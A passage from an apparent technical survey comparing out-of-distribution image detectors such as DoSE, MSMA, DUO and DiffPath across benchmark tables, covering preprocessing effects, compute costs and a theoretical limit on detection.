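Differences in preparing the images are visible on another pair. The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against CelebA, with Glow as the density model.

| Detector | Morningstar and colleagues | Graham and colleagues | Javid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality test | 0.848 | 0.403 | 0.469 |
| WAIC | 0.928 | 0.525 | 0.469 |
| DoSE | 0.995 | 0.546 | 0.456 |

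All three methods detect faces well in one group's experiments but perform near or below chance in the other two groups'. Because the methods differ, the cause is probably something they share, and the face images are the obvious candidate. CelebA photographs have to be shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Keeping only every sixth pixel leaves abrupt jumps between neighbours, which a density model needs many bits to encode. Averaging blocks of pixels instead gives smooth images that need few bits. Uneven resizing had also inflated DiffPath's first result on this pair.

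This affects the tie between DoSE and MSMA. On the five of the nine pairs that involve CelebA, DoSE averages 0.979 in Heng's table and 0.693 in Javid's. On the other four, it averages 0.863 and 0.768. Javid's Glow models may also have been weaker, but most of the difference between the tables comes from the CelebA faces.

### Two benchmark tables side by side

The averages below are over the nine pairs that both groups report, so their tables can be compared directly. CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA are the in-distribution sets, and CIFAR-100 is an additional OOD set.

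| Detector | Heng's table | Javid's table |
|---|---|---|
| DUO | – | 0.969 |
| MSMA | 0.928 | – |
| DoSE on Glow | 0.928 | 0.726 |
| EigenScore | – | 0.925 |
| DiffPath, CelebA network | 0.918 | 0.813 |
| DiffPathV2 | – | 0.889 |
| LMD | 0.868 | 0.816 |
| GEPC | – | 0.856 |
| Typicality test on Glow | 0.832 | 0.751 |
| SCOPED | – | 0.803 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.742 | 0.886 |
| Raw diffusion likelihood | 0.652 | 0.618 |
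| WAIC on Glow | 0.601 | 0.729 |
| Background ratio on Glow | 0.524 | – |
| File-size correction on diffusion | 0.459 | 0.613 |

Heng's and Javid's tables rank the detectors differently. LMD is well ahead of DDPM-OOD in Heng's but behind it in Javid's, and DoSE ties for first in Heng's but ranks below most of the diffusion detectors in Javid's. Both tables place the raw diffusion likelihood near the bottom, though ahead of its file-size correction.

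MSMA has the best average in Heng's table, both over all twelve pairs and over these nine, but Javid and colleagues left it out of their table. Most of DUO's lead over MSMA comes from CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Without that pair, MSMA averages 0.968 and DUO 0.980, and MSMA needs 10 function evaluations while DUO needs 197. These two averages come from different networks and test images, and Rouzoumka's group later got lower results for MSMA with a modified set-up, so it is still unclear how the two detectors compare.

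In both papers, the group that ran the comparison was also proposing a detector. DDPM-OOD, LMD, DiffPath, DiffPathV2 and SCOPED all do worse on CIFAR-10 against SVHN in Javid's runs than their inventors reported, while EigenScore, which shares an author with DUO, does slightly better. This could happen without any impropriety, because inventors know better than rivals which settings suit their method. The gap can be large. In DiffPath's worst result, its AUROC for SVHN against CelebA was 0.979 in Heng's test and 0.328 in Javid's, though both used a network trained on CelebA.

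### Cost, extra networks and similar images

The next table compares what the diffusion detectors require. Javid's group measured the times for a single image on one A100 GPU. The last column gives the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. These figures also come from Javid's group, except that the MSMA figure comes from Heng's group and the Projection Regret figure is the published one.

| Detector | Function evaluations | Seconds | New diffusion model for each dataset | Outside network | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 |
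|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | 10,000 | 190.85 | yes | LPIPS | 0.601 |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 9.48 | yes | none | 0.880 |
| Projection Regret | 6,720 | – | yes | LPIPS | 0.775 |
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 3.62 | yes | LPIPS | 0.618 |
| DUO | 197 | 0.28 | yes | none | 0.876 |
| GEPC | 16 | 0.15 | yes | none | 0.582 |
| MSMA | 10 | – | yes | none | 0.615 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.29 | no | none | 0.554 |
| SCOPED | about 4 | – | no | none | 0.553 |

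DUO uses 197 evaluations but takes about as long as DiffPath, because it can run them in parallel while DiffPath must run its steps in order. DDPM-OOD's evaluation count is lower than the 5,050 in its own paper because the later groups used a reduced version. The corrected flow and VAE baselines also need a new model for each dataset, and WAIC needs several models per dataset.

No detector in the table combines low compute, a reusable network and good results on similar images. SCOPED and DiffPath reuse one network but are close to chance at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The two detectors that do well on this pair measure how the denoiser responds to small changes, and both need a model of the in-distribution data.

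The near-OOD pair, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, separates the methods more sharply than SVHN does. In Javid's table, eleven of thirteen detectors score between 0.476 and 0.618 on it, including DoSE, WAIC and the typicality test. DiffPathV2's published AUROC on this pair was 0.994, but the re-run gave 0.535, so the earlier doubts about the published figure look justified. When the pair is reversed, no detector in the table exceeds 0.657.

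Two non-diffusion results in Heng's table stand out on the near-OOD pair. The file-size correction reached 0.736 with Glow, but only 0.519 with the diffusion model. Improved CD, an energy-based model, reached 0.830, and it scored 0.910 against SVHN. An energy-based model assigns each image a density, but the densities of all images need not add up to one. Nobody has re-run either method in the later comparisons.

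On the two CIFAR datasets, detectors that start from a labelled classifier still have an advantage on similar images, though for CIFAR-10 it has become small. In 2025, Järve and colleagues reported near-OOD scores of 0.906 for CIFAR-10 and 0.802 for CIFAR-100, using nearest neighbours on classifier features. DUO, which uses no labels, scored 0.876 and 0.657 on the two CIFAR pairs, which make up part of those tests. With ImageNet as the training set, however, the diffusion detector DISC beat the best classifier-based detector in the 2026 comparison by Jaziri and colleagues. The OOD sets in that comparison included handwritten digits and corrupted or mirrored photographs, so the result doesn't show which kind of detector is better at telling similar classes apart.

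### No score works against every OOD set

Better engineering can't remove all of these weaknesses. Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath proved in 2021 that no detector can guarantee better-than-chance performance without an assumption about the OOD data.

For any detection score with continuous values, some OOD distribution gives an AUROC of 0.25. One such distribution contains only the in-distribution inputs that the score ranks in the less unusual half. If each score is replaced by its percentile among in-distribution inputs, the in-distribution percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the OOD percentiles between 0 and 0.5. The chance that an OOD percentile exceeds a random in-distribution percentile is its average value, so the AUROC is 0.25. This holds whether the score is a likelihood, a reconstruction error or the output of a classifier.

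Detectors also fail on less artificial data than this OOD set, which contains only normal images that arguably no one would want flagged. MSMA can't detect the earlier Gaussian data with too much variance in half of the dimensions and too little in the rest, and the typicality test barely detects CIFAR-100 under a CIFAR-10 model.

If two detectors have the same false-alarm rate but flag different in-distribution inputs, neither can be better against every OOD set. Detector A flags some normal inputs that detector B doesn't, and B flags an equal share that A doesn't. If the OOD data look like the first group, A catches all of them and B catches none, and the reverse is true if they look like the second group.

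Averages over the benchmark pairs mostly measure how well a detector finds house numbers and faces, because SVHN and CelebA each appear in five of the nine shared pairs. Only one pair, which includes CIFAR-100, tests similar content, and its result is far more relevant to a user who expects unfamiliar animals among familiar ones.
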